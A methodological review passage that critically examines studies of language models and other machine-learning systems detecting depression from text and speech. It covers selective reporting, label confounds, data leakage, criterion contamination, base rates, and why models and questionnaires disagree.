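Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025) show in *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* how much the choice of model can matter. They reviewed 105 studies of recorded speech. Most analysed the sound of the voice, and only 15 used the words. They pooled the highest and the lowest result each study reported instead of choosing one model per study.

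| Measure | Average of the highest results | Average of the lowest results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 63% |
| Specificity | 83% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 81% | 64% |

The lowest results understate what the technology can do, since researchers often include a weak model as a baseline. But a review that kept only the highest results would have reported 81% without showing that other reasonable choices on the same recordings gave much lower figures.

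The best-scoring model's lead is partly real, because some models are better than others, and partly chance. Suppose a study tests ten models, each of which would be right about 70% of people in the long run. On 100 test participants, a model's measured accuracy is typically 4 or 5 points above or below 70%. If the models made their errors independently, the best of the ten would score about 77% on average, although none is better than the others. With 1,000 participants it would score only about 72%, which is one reason to trust large test sets more. In practice chance adds less than this, because models tested on the same people tend to make the same mistakes.

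Researchers can avoid this kind of luck by choosing the model on one group of people and testing it on another. Reviewers can't correct for it afterwards, and two reviews may not even choose the same result from a study. Fisher and colleagues' review lists the Korean diary study by Shin and colleagues with a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 95%, while Zhang and colleagues' review lists it with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 76%. Both pairs of figures describe written diaries from the same 91 people, but they seem to come from different models or settings.

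All three reviews looked for publication bias and found little sign of it. Their tests check whether small studies with poor results are missing, so they can't detect a practice common to all the studies, such as reporting the best of many attempts. Zhang and colleagues also dropped 68 older papers for having too few citations, which could favour studies with striking results.

### Do clinician labels make better models?

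In Zhang and colleagues' review, models trained on clinicians' diagnoses did better than models trained on PHQ-9 scores, with an average r of 0.688 against 0.500. If sensitivity and specificity are set equal, both are about 85% with clinicians' diagnoses and 74% with PHQ-9 scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the label is a key factor in performance, and they recommend using clinicians' diagnoses when available.

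Their own table of the 15 models gives reason for doubt:

| Label | Written text | Transcribed speech |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician diagnosis | 1 model | 7 models |
| PHQ-9 score | 7 models | 0 models |

All but one of the models with a clinician's label used speech, and every model with a questionnaire label used writing, so these data can't show whether the label or the type of text made the difference. Zhang and colleagues compared speech with writing and found a gap of nearly the same size, 0.687 against 0.529, but set it aside because it narrowly missed statistical significance.

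The type of model is tangled up with the label too. Five of the six deep learning models had clinician labels, while six of the nine simpler models had questionnaire labels. Applying the three-step conversion to each model's sensitivity and specificity and taking plain averages gives the following:

| Type of model | Clinician diagnosis | PHQ-9 score |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 0.74 (5 models) | 0.72 (1 model) |
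| Simpler methods | 0.54 (3 models) | 0.45 (6 models) |
| All | 0.67 (8 models) | 0.49 (7 models) |

The overall gap of 0.18 shrinks to 0.02 among the deep models and 0.09 among the simpler ones. These groups are far too small to prove that the label makes no difference, but little of the gap can be confidently attributed to it.

There are fewer independent studies than the table suggests, because three of the eight clinician-label models come from one Thai study of transcribed speech. Zhang and colleagues treat them as models of three separate groups of 80 people, but Fisher and colleagues list a single group of 80 for that study. If Fisher and colleagues are right, the same 80 people are counted three times.

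The Thai study also compared 40 patients with 40 healthy volunteers. This design makes detection easier because diagnosed patients are often clearly ill and researchers usually screen volunteers to make sure they are well, so few people in the sample are hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues' table includes a Korean study of transcribed interviews that also compared 83 patients with 83 healthy volunteers. The two highest accuracies outside the DAIC in Fisher and colleagues' review, 99% and 96%, come from written narratives by the same 124 patients and 77 healthy volunteers, all Russian speakers.

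Detection is harder when the comparison group is also unwell. Another Korean study used transcripts of routine psychiatric interviews with 60 depressed patients and 17 patients with other mental illnesses. Its model flagged 96% of the depressed patients, but also 75% of the others. Its 79% accuracy is barely above the 78% it would get by calling every patient depressed. In a Chinese study, ChatGPT distinguished 64 depressed patients from 75 anxious ones with 68% accuracy, based on their conversations with a chatbot about daily life. The studies with healthy volunteers used other models and other languages, so the comparison group may not be the only reason for the difference in accuracy. Still, the lower figures are more relevant to a clinic, which would mostly need to tell depressed patients from patients with other problems.

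A fair test of how the choice of label affects accuracy would change only the label and keep the people, text and model the same. Tonge and Adams ran such a test on health records that contained no text, and the AUC hardly changed. Language studies could do the same wherever participants have both a questionnaire result and a diagnosis. They would also have to ensure that the clinician did not base the diagnosis on the conversation given to the model, because that alone can inflate accuracy.

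### A strong result from chats with an AI service

The Ash model has some of the best published figures for typed text. Its evaluation, *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, has appeared in two versions with rather different results.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test users | 842 | 422 |
| Correlation with PHQ-9 total | 0.80 | 0.67 |
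| AUC at a cut-off of 10 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.6 points | 3.98 points |

For the November version, the researchers used 420 of the 842 held-out users to choose the best stage of each model's training and kept the other 422 for the final test. This prevents a lucky choice made on the test data from inflating the final score. The split may explain some of the drop, but the researchers also changed the training data between versions, so its effect is unknown. The November figures are the better ones to quote for the Ash results.

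The difference affects how the model compares with others. In the June version, the researchers divided the error by the length of the scale and reported an advantage of 34% to 39% over models tested on the transcribed DAIC interviews, whose errors were 3.55 to 3.85 points on the 24-point PHQ-8. An error of 3.98 on the 27-point PHQ-9 is 14.7% of the scale, and the DAIC errors are 14.8% to 16.0%, so most of the advantage disappears. The result is still respectable, because Ash users choose what to write about and are not asked about a list of symptoms.

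The November model also ranks people well at other levels of severity, with an AUC above 0.80 for every cut-off from 3 to 24. It is weaker at recognising people who are not depressed. At the cut-off of 10 its specificity is 64%, so it flags more than a third of the people who scored below 10. Only about 76 of the 422 test users scored that low, so the specificity has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

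Some of these errors may lie in the questionnaire answers. The researchers asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check 750 training users' conversations against their PHQ-9 answers. It judged that the conversation contradicted the score for 33% of users with totals from 0 to 4, but for 3% of those with totals from 10 to 14. A quarter of the lowest scorers had answered "not at all" to every question. The check is limited because the judging model had only the conversation as evidence, and a person who mentions a bad day may not have had a bad fortnight.

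The seven Ash staff who wrote the paper all hold equity in the company, Slingshot AI. Neither the data nor the code is public, so nobody outside can repeat the analysis. The reference label is the PHQ-9 alone, with no diagnostic interviews. The test users came from the same service as the training users and had chosen to fill in the questionnaire. The researchers acknowledge that they may not represent all of Ash's users, let alone the general population.

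The researchers propose using the model to follow people over time and to alert staff when someone gets worse. The reported figures come from one estimate per person, so they don't show whether the model can detect change. Testing that would take repeated questionnaires from the same users.

### The same model in a different group

Study samples usually contain far more depressed people than a general population does, which raises a model's positive predictive value. Fisher and colleagues' average sensitivity of 0.76 and balanced accuracy of 0.71 correspond to a specificity of 0.66. The averages come from different sets of studies, so combining them is only illustrative and doesn't describe any real model. The table applies this sensitivity and specificity to groups of 1,000 people.

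| Labelled cases per 1,000 | Cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged people who are cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38 | 323 | 11% |
| 100 | 76 | 306 | 20% |
| 250 | 190 | 255 | 43% |
| 500 | 380 | 170 | 69% |
| 820 | 623 | 61 | 91% |

The row with 100 cases is roughly what a screening programme for the general population would face. The model flags 382 people, and four in five of them are false alarms. Still, a flag raises a person's chance of being a case from 10% to 20%, while the chance for a person without a flag falls to about 4%. Whether the flag is useful depends on the follow-up. A short questionnaire for 382 people costs little, but a clinical interview for each of them would overwhelm most services.

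The row with 500 cases resembles a typical study that recruits equal numbers of patients and controls. Such a study could truthfully report that 69% of the people flagged were cases. The average positive predictive value in Fisher and colleagues' review is higher, at 78%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, cases would have to make up about 61% of the group to produce that figure.

Ash users are close to the bottom row, since 82% of them scored 10 or more. In the June version of the evaluation, the model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 63%, so about 92% of the people it flagged were cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a group with 10% cases, only 22% of the people it flagged would be cases. Even that is optimistic, because people who are not seeking help would write differently, which would probably change the sensitivity and specificity.

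If the label is a PHQ-9 score, a correct flag is still not a diagnosis.

### What studies leave out

Readers often can't make such calculations because the papers lack the necessary numbers. Of the 50 results that Fisher and colleagues considered for pooling, 33 included a sensitivity and only 14 an AUC. Among the 73 results on the DAIC interviews, two included an AUC and three a specificity. Phiri and colleagues read 152 papers in full and excluded 90 for lacking the information needed to calculate an effect.

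In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues examined 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions from text. Almost three quarters of the studies concerned depression, and two thirds used social media.

| What the paper reports | Share of 201 studies |
|---|---|
| Standard accuracy measures for classification | 93% |
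| Number of texts | 86% |
| Number of participants | 39% |
| A standard diagnostic tool or manual for the label | 32% |
| Any demographic information | 21% |
| Rigorous testing in a realistic clinical setting | 0% |

The number of participants matters because several texts from one person are not independent. Ten thousand posts could come from 5,000 people or from 50. If a person's texts appear in both the training and test data, the model may recognise that person's habits instead of depression. In one study of typed therapy messages in Fisher and colleagues' review, each of 94 clients contributed three texts to training and one to the test. The model's 60% accuracy therefore measures how well it does on clients in its training data, and is weak evidence of how well it would do on new clients.

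Without demographic information, nobody can check whether a model works equally well for different groups. Only five of the 201 papers mentioned fairness.

Zhang and colleagues scored each paper on how completely it reported its methods. Higher scores were associated with better results and accounted for 71% of the variation between models. They take this as a reason to follow reporting guidelines more closely. There are good reasons to do that, but fuller reporting doesn't make a model more accurate. The scores also differ by type of label. All seven models trained on questionnaire labels come from papers that scored 14 or lower, while seven of the eight trained on clinician labels come from papers that scored 15 or higher.

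A reader can judge most studies from a short list of figures and facts:

- The number of people in the training and test sets, with confirmation that nobody is in both.
- The number of labelled cases and non-cases in the test set.
- The source of the label, the cut-off, and the time between the label and the text.
- The four counts behind every percentage, which are cases flagged, cases missed, false alarms and non-cases left unflagged.
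- The AUC, and for severity the mean absolute error beside the error from giving everyone the same score.
- The number of models the researchers tried, and which data they used to choose among them.
- A description of the non-cases, especially whether they were healthy volunteers or people with other problems.
- The result on people from a different place or service, with the model and its threshold unchanged.

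## Checking whether the text already contains the answer

Suppose a nurse reads the nine PHQ-9 questions aloud to the woman who scored 12 and records her replies. When asked about sleep, she answers, "Nearly every day. I was up at four again." A model given the transcript correctly estimates a total of 12, but only by adding up answers she had already given. It would be right about almost everyone interviewed this way, and that accuracy would not show whether it can recognise depression in a diary, an email or a conversation about work.

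Psychologists call it criterion contamination when the label (the criterion) and the model's input come from the same questions or the same judgement, which inflates the accuracy. Milder forms are common. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, cite a 2024 study by Ganesan and colleagues in which 963 patients filled in the PHQ-9 online and then wrote in detail about their depression over the same two weeks. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates from these accounts correlated at 0.70 with the PHQ-9 totals, about twice the usual figure for text messages or Facebook posts.

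### The same people in two interviews

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each of them twice in one sitting. The life-history interview came first, with 31 broad questions about education, relationships, daily habits, health and the future. The structured interview followed, with ten yes/no questions about the symptoms of major depression in the past two weeks and the distress they caused. The number of "yes" answers, from 0 to 10, was the label.

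Three language models, none trained on these data, then judged from transcripts of the speech which of the ten items applied, once using the structured interview ("Mirror") and once using the life history ("Non-Mirror"). The participants had also filled in the PHQ-9, which provided a second label that came from neither interview.

| Model | Structured interview: correlation with its own score | Life history: correlation with the same score | Structured interview: correlation with PHQ-9 | Life history: correlation with PHQ-9 |
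|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 Turbo's count was off by an average of 0.32 with the structured interview and 1.23 with the life history, where only 37% of the items it marked as present matched the person's answers. The structured interview still gave no clear advantage in estimating the PHQ-9. The PHQ-9 correlated at 0.58 with the interview score, so even a perfect copy of that score would have correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, because a correlation of 0.54 among 110 people is compatible with a true value from about 0.39 to 0.66.

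Li and colleagues conclude that the near-perfect figures measure reliability, not validity. The model acts as a second scorer of the same interview, so its scores should agree closely with the first scorer's. The human scorers also agreed closely, with a median agreement of 0.93 on the ten items. Correlations between two different methods of measuring the same trait are usually much lower, and psychologists regard anything above about 0.30 as good. By that standard, the correlations of 0.56 to 0.63 from a life history are more impressive.

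The reliability of the label supports their interpretation. The ten answers had an internal consistency of 0.66, and a score with that reliability can correlate at most at √0.66 = 0.81 with any measure that doesn't share its errors. Internal consistency tends to understate reliability when items cover different symptoms, so the true limit may be higher. The models reached 0.90, which a model could do by reading the answers and repeating their errors. For example, if a student misheard the question about appetite and said "no", the model would repeat the mistake and be counted as correct.

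The life-history questions also touched on depression, since they covered sleep, appetite and past mental health. Leaving out the sleep item lowered the correlation by only about 0.04, and leaving out appetite made almost no difference, but the researchers didn't test the mental health questions in this way.

### When scoring an interview is the real task

A clinic or a drug trial sometimes needs a second scorer. *LlaMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2026) used 541 recorded sessions with 277 adult psychiatric inpatients. In each session, a trained research assistant conducted and scored the MADRS interview, giving 5,804 item and total ratings across all sessions. The researchers had 25 openly available language models score the transcripts.

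To score each item, the models received the definition of one symptom and the part of the conversation about it. The sum of the ten scores was off by 3.6 points out of 60 for the best model and by about 4 for most of the larger ones. Asking for the total in one step was less accurate. Qwen 2.5 72B was off by 5.5 points that way, compared with 3.8 when it scored the items separately.

Errors were smallest for reduced appetite, at 0.4 to 0.5 points for the better models, and about twice as large for visible sadness. A patient can describe their appetite, but the rater judges visible sadness largely from the patient's face and posture, which a transcript leaves out.

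These results are relevant to anyone who wants to replace or check a rater. For example, a trial that interviews patients at 20 hospitals could use a model to find raters whose scores have drifted from the others'. The right comparison is the disagreement between two human raters of the same session. But each session had only one rater, so we can't tell from this study whether an error of 3.6 points is larger or smaller than a second rater's would be. In training, the raters had agreed well on other recordings, with a kappa of at least 0.80.

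The model scored half-hour interviews in which the interviewer had already asked for the relevant facts. The results are therefore not evidence that a model can detect depression in people whom nobody has questioned about their symptoms.

When annotators label posts for depression by reading them, the labels come from the same text the model is given. High accuracy then shows only that the model's labels match the annotators', and no test within the dataset can reveal what both missed.

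### Testing the interviewer's words alone

In the DAIC interviews, the label comes from a separate PHQ-8, so a model doesn't read the answers that made up the score. Its input can still reveal the label through the questions asked by Ellie, the on-screen interviewer. Ellie asks whether the person has ever been diagnosed with depression and, after a "yes", asks follow-up questions such as how long ago that was and whether the person still goes to therapy. A model can learn to look for these follow-up questions and ignore everything the participant says.

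Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, tested this by training models on Ellie's words only. Their measure was F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV)

The scores here are F1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. On 35 interviews outside the training set, a transformer scored 0.72 using the participants' words and 0.84 using those of Ellie, the virtual interviewer. A graph network, which learns how strongly each word indicates depression, scored 0.85 with the participants' words and 0.88 with Ellie's. Labelling all 35 people "not depressed" would have scored 0.40.

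The transformer trained on Ellie's words scored 0.84 when given only the second half of each interview and 0.60 when given only the first half. Most of the personal questions about mental health come in the second half.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the test on more data, including an Italian collection of interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 others.

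| Transcribed interviews | Transformer, participant's words | Transformer, interviewer's words | Graph network, participant's words | Graph network, interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, 116 people | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC, 35 people used to choose the model | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC, 47 people kept for the final test | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The Italian result is striking because the interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The final DAIC test is less clear. The transformer did worse with the interviewer's words than with the participant's, and the graph network did only slightly better. Both graph network scores also fell by 0.26, which suggests that choosing the best settings on 35 people had inflated them. The leak is real, but the early figures probably overstate how much it helps a model on new people.

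Many published results could be affected. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning* (Danylenko and Unold, 2025) assessed 66 papers that estimated PHQ-8 scores from sound, video or transcripts of the original DAIC interviews. Of these, 28 gave the model the interviewer's turns, and another 17 didn't describe their data well enough to tell. If other interview collections have the same problem, that would help explain why clinical interviews had the highest average accuracy in Fisher and colleagues' review.

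The test takes little work because it only requires training the same model again on the interviewer's side of the conversation. If the result comes close to the full model's, the full model's accuracy can't be credited to the participant's language. Watawana and colleagues suggest using the participant's words alone, but a bare "yes" means little without the question, and answers about past treatment remain in the text. One participant told Ellie they had had no therapy since their teens, which reveals the same thing as her follow-up question.

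### Removing explicit mentions

A post that includes "my psychiatrist diagnosed me with depression" already contains the label. A researcher can measure how much a model relies on such statements by deleting them and testing the model again.

A simple keyword rule is a useful baseline for judging a model's accuracy. In *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025), experts labelled posts by reading them. Of the posts labelled as depressed, 27% contained no word such as "depressed" or "depression", while about 22% of the other posts did. A rule that flags every post with such a word would therefore have a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of about 78%, for a balanced accuracy of about 75%. A model with a balanced accuracy of 80% on these posts would be about five points better than the keyword rule.

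When the input is a person's whole posting history, deleting only the post that supplied the label isn't enough. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026), a study of eight conditions on Reddit, removed only that post and warns that other disclosures may remain in the history. A thorough search would also cover drug names, therapy appointments and hospital stays. These deletions also remove some real evidence, because depressed people do talk about their treatment. The score after deletion is therefore a low estimate of how well the model detects symptoms, but it is a better guide than the original score to how the model would perform on people who have no diagnosis to mention.

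### Splitting the data by person

Suppose a man in the depressed group posts about his terrier and his night shifts. If half his posts are in the training set and the rest are in the test set, a model can learn to associate terriers and night shifts with depression. It will then classify his test posts correctly, but it may misclassify other dog owners who aren't depressed.

The clearest demonstration uses recorded speech instead of text. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut the DAIC recordings into short segments and always tested on the same 714 segments from 38 people. They trained once on segments from other people only, and once on a set of the same size that included 714 segments from the 38 test speakers. Including the test speakers raised one model's accuracy from 58.74% to 97.65%. The same model could also be trained to identify the speaker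 in 91% of the test segments. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies of depression and recorded speech, and judged that 12 had leaked data between training and testing or were at high risk of it.

The effect can also be large with text. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) cites Hammad and Rababah's study of social media posts, which showed that cutting up and duplicating posts before splitting them into training and test sets can put pieces of one post in both. Splitting the original posts first lowered the average F1 from about 0.96 to 0.67. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites research by Soldaini and colleagues in which letting the same authors appear in both sets inflated performance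 by 5 to 10 percentage points. That research concerned authorship tasks, so the figure for depression could differ.

A search for similar wording can miss copies. Boulila and colleagues used 262,276 Reddit records, including 113,081 altered versions of other posts, which researchers add to give a model more examples. After an ordinary random split, a search for similar wording flagged 29.1% of the test records. Tracing each record to its original showed that 50.2% had another version of the same post in the training set, including 30% of the records that the search did not flag.

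Researchers can keep the same people from appearing in both training and evaluation by assigning each person to one set before cutting, copying or rewording any samples. Danylenko and Unold found that 6 of their 66 papers had the same people in both sets, and they couldn't rule it out for another 16. In their own experiments with sound, transcripts and both together, a model trained and evaluated on different people did worse than predicting the average score for everyone.

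### Testing on text gathered for another purpose

A model can pass all three of these checks and still depend on how one research team collected its data. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) rebuilt a published model for transcripts of Chinese interviews. It had an AUC of 0.98 on new people from the same collection. They then applied it unchanged to two other sets of Chinese interviews, and its AUC was 0.67 on the first, which had 36 people. On the second, which had 62 people, the AUC ranged from 0.42 to 0.56 depending on the cut-off for depression, about the same as guessing.

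The new sets also differed in their patients, questions and labels, and they were small, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to leaks. The Mirror study avoided most of these differences by using the same people for both kinds of text, and the fall from 0.90 to about 0.57 shows how much of the original result depended on the symptom questions. Researchers with written data could compare an essay about someone's mood with messages the same person sent that month for other reasons.

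Where a second text isn't available, parts of the first can be compared. Ishikawa and Duke used a language model to pick out passages that mention many symptoms and passages that mention few from the same person's DAIC interview. A model trained on the transcripts gave the symptom-rich passages a probability of depression that was 0.42 higher on average. For a model trained on sound, the difference was close to zero. The person was equally depressed in both passages, so the text model was responding mainly to the topic. This can be useful in a clinic, where symptoms are discussed, but everyday messages may never mention them.

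### Correct estimates without support in the text

The opposite problem is a text that contains too little. If a man never mentions sleep in an interview and scored 0 for sleep problems, a model that guesses "no sleep problem" is right. But it could have made the same guess without the interview, because most people score 0.

*EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often transcripts of speech contain enough evidence to decide whether a person has a given symptom. Its main data cover 343 people in two collections, the extended DAIC and a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews. Pairing each person with eight symptoms gave 2,744 pairs. A statement counted as evidence only if it was about the person, referred to the questionnaire's time window, covered the symptom, and was not taken back later. "My mother can't sleep" fails the first condition, and "I had insomnia in college" fails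 the second.

Three language models judged the pairs, and a statistical model combined their votes. By this measure, 82.8% of the pairs had no evidence or only partial evidence. The share with sufficient evidence was 74.1% in the Chinese interviews and 1.9% in the DAIC. Part of that gap may have arisen because a language model had reformatted the DAIC transcripts and nobody had verified that this preserved their meaning.

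The researchers then had three small language models predict whether the symptom was present, using four different prompts. Depending on the model and prompt, between 69.2% (18 of 26) and 96.9% (31 of 32) of the predictions that matched the label lacked sufficient support. The test used only 87 pairs from 76 people, with one run per combination of model and prompt. The combination with the highest percentage got only 32 of the 87 pairs right.

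The way the judges' votes were combined also raises the figures. No pair was judged to have sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent, so every correct "no" counted as unsupported, whatever the person had said. But 76.0% of the pairs in which the person did have the symptom also lacked sufficient evidence.

The best support for the finding comes from human annotators. Two annotators separately assessed 120 pairs without seeing the automated judgements, and a third settled their disagreements. They agreed with the automated result 76.5% of the time. The average share of correct predictions without support was 79.1% using their judgements and 81.8% using the automated ones. The annotators also recognised 80% to 92% of the changes in transcripts altered to test the rules, for example by making a statement refer to someone else. Individual language models recognised only 4% to 28%.

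About 80% of the correct predictions were unsupported, close to the 82.8% of all pairs that lacked sufficient evidence, as would be expected if correctness had little to do with the evidence. The study had too few pairs to establish this for models in general. To check a particular model, a researcher can compare its accuracy for each symptom with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and ask a reader to mark the passage that supports each of, say, 100 correct estimates.

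## Finding out why a model and a questionnaire disagree about a person

Even a model that works on new people, using text that doesn't give the label away, will disagree with the questionnaire about many people. With the average accuracy in Fisher and colleagues' review, and one person in ten scoring above the questionnaire's cut-off, the two would disagree on 330 of every 1,000 people. Studies count all of these disagreements as the model's errors, but some people fill in the questionnaire inaccurately, and sometimes the two results differ because they describe different things.

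### Six explanations and their signs

Suppose a man scores 4 on the PHQ-9, and a model estimates 13 from a month of his typed diary. Six explanations are worth checking, and more than one can apply.

| Explanation | Sign that points to it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire error | His answers contradict what he wrote about the same two weeks, or he marked "not at all" for everything | Ask him again, and ask what he meant |
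| Model error | The passages behind the estimate describe someone else, or a symptom he says he doesn't have | Read those passages in full |
| Different time windows | The worst entries are older than the two weeks the PHQ-9 covers | Date each passage |
| Different ideas of depression | The diary is full of grief or worry, but he sleeps, eats and works as usual | Compare the two results symptom by symptom |
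| Text too thin to judge | The diary says nothing about most of the nine symptoms | Count the symptoms that have a supporting passage |
| Score near the cut-off | The totals are close but on opposite sides, such as 9 and 11 | Compare totals instead of yes/no labels |

*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) sorts 904 disagreements between language models and psychiatrists by cause. Psychiatrists interviewed 101 cancer patients and scored 39 symptoms and problems from 0 to 3 as they talked. Three language models then scored the transcripts. A disagreement meant that one score was 0 or 1 and the other was 2 or 3. The study compared the models with psychiatrists, so questionnaire error did not cause any of these disagreements.

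A psychiatrist who reviewed the disagreements attributed 39% of GPT-4o's, 33% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 29% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to ambiguous speech, meaning that the transcript could not settle which score was right. Among the clear errors, the models most often misjudged how frequent, lasting or disruptive a symptom was. In other cases they used the wrong time frame, confused physical illness with distress, or mistook a lasting personality trait for a symptom. The reviewer didn't know which model had produced each score but did see both scores and the model's written reasons, which could have influenced the reviewer's judgments. A second reviewer checked 150 of the cases and agreed well with the first on which were ambiguous (kappa 0.82).

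When a text mentions few symptoms, whether a model and a questionnaire disagree can depend on how the prompt tells the model to rate the unmentioned ones. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, ran 11 openly available models, with many variations of the instructions, on transcripts of 189 DAIC interviews. Telling the models to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent cut the share of people they flagged by a median of 27 percentage points.

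When a score is near the cut-off, the questionnaire's own error may be enough to explain the disagreement. Given Wang and colleagues' standard error of about 2.1 points, a person whose true level is 9 would score 10 or more about four times in ten. Models also perform poorly in this range. Xian, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment*, found that a model's severity ratings of clinical interviews agreed poorly with a human rater's, particularly for mild depression.

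### The odds before anyone reads the text

Some explanations are more likely than others from the start, because the questionnaire and the model are not equally accurate. We take the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity as 85% each, as in the comparison with interviews, and the model's as 76% and 66%, the averages from Fisher and colleagues' review. We also assume for now that the questionnaire and the model make errors independently, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is mistaken too.

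In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are depressed, 100 × 0.85 × 0.24 = 20 people are depressed and positive only on the questionnaire. Another 900 × 0.15 × 0.66 = 89 people have the same results but are not depressed. So 20 of the 109 people with this pattern, or 19%, are depressed. The same calculation gives the percentages for the other patterns.

| Result | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed | Share if 40% of the group are depressed |
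|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 65 | 46 | 58% | 89% |
| Questionnaire only | 20 | 89 | 19% | 58% |
| Model only | 11 | 260 | 4% | 21% |
| Both negative | 4 | 505 | 1% | 4% |

A person flagged by the model but not by the questionnaire is less likely to be depressed than someone picked at random from the group (4% against 10%). A positive questionnaire multiplies the odds of depression by 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = 5.7, and a negative one divides them by the same number. A positive model result multiplies them by only 0.76 ÷ 0.34 = 2.2, which isn't enough to cancel a negative questionnaire. With the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 87% to cancel it.

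In the same table, the best argument for the model is that it flags 11 of the 15 depressed people the questionnaire misses. However, it also raises 260 false alarms.

The 76% and 66% come from studies that used a mixture of labels, many of them from questionnaires, so a model's accuracy against interviews could be higher or lower. The assumption that the model and the questionnaire make independent errors is even more doubtful. Exhaustion from a physical illness can raise a person's questionnaire score and also fill their diary with complaints. Someone who plays down their symptoms on a form may do the same in writing. A model trained on questionnaire scores also learns some of the questionnaire's mistakes.

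Suppose the model flags 60% of the 135 people whom the questionnaire wrongly flags, instead of 34%, and misses half of the 15 depressed people whom the questionnaire misses, instead of 24%. Its overall sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The two now disagree about 303 people instead of 381, but the share of people positive on both who are depressed falls to 46%. Among those flagged by the model alone, the share falls to 3%, and the model finds only 7 or 8 of the 15 cases the questionnaire misses. Among those flagged by the questionnaire alone, the share rises to 23%. It would rise to 27% if only the overlap in false alarms increased, but fall to 16% if only the overlap in missed cases did.

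Adding a second model doesn't resolve the disagreement. Lin found that models tended to differ from the questionnaire in the same direction, so two models that agree don't provide independent evidence.

### Sixteen confident errors

The DepressLLM study is the best-known evidence that a model can be right when the questionnaire is wrong. Moon and colleagues took 16 people for whom the model, using transcripts of their spoken memories, had disagreed with the questionnaire about which side of the cut-off they were on, with a confidence of at least 0.95. Two psychiatrists reviewed the cases separately.

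| Cases | PHQ-9 total | Model's estimate | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 4 | 8 to 24 | Depressed | Depressed |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | 0 | Not depressed | Not depressed |
| 2 | 5 and 11 | 0 | Not depressed | Depressed |
| 2 | 0 | 10 and 15 | Not depressed | Depressed |

Both agreed with the model in the first 12 cases, and they never both agreed with the questionnaire. They suggested that some people had expressed their distress as physical complaints, had little awareness of their mood, or had come to regard it as normal. Moon and colleagues conclude that the model's confident outputs may sometimes reflect clinical reality better than the PHQ-9 does.

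The review is much weaker evidence than 12 out of 16 suggests, because the psychiatrists had the same transcripts as the model and did not interview anyone. A transcript that is mostly about a terrible event, with little about the last two weeks, can mislead a psychiatrist in the same way as a model. In seven of the ten cases that both the psychiatrists and the model called depressed, the psychiatrists commented that the person's current mood was unclear or that the model gave past events too much weight.

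The psychiatrists reviewed only cases in which the model and the questionnaire disagreed. The model had called 12 of these 16 people depressed, so a reviewer who answered "depressed" every time would also have agreed with it 12 times. Psychiatrist A answered "depressed" for 10 people and psychiatrist B for 14, and the kappa for agreement between them was only 0.38. Including cases in which the model and the questionnaire agreed would have shown how often the psychiatrists see depression in any account of a painful memory.

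Clinicians may be prone to seeing symptoms that aren't there. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, 108 early-career clinicians rated recordings of three simulated psychiatric interviews, and ten language models rated the transcripts. Compared with an expert panel, the clinicians tended to make this error. The models more often answered that an item was "not assessable".

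The 16 cases are also the ones where the model was most certain, so they probably contain the most striking stories, and they are poor evidence about the model's ordinary errors.

The cut-off was 5, the lower limit of mild symptoms, rather than the usual 10. Six of the 16 people scored 4 or 5, where a single point can change the label. With a cut-off of 10, four cases, three of them among the 12, would not have been disagreements because both totals were below 10.

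The paper doesn't report any blinding. The psychiatrists discuss the PHQ-9 scores, the model's reasoning and its confidence in their comments, so they had seen all three by then. They may have made their judgements before seeing them, but the paper doesn't report this. Their initials match those of two corresponding authors, who helped to design the study.

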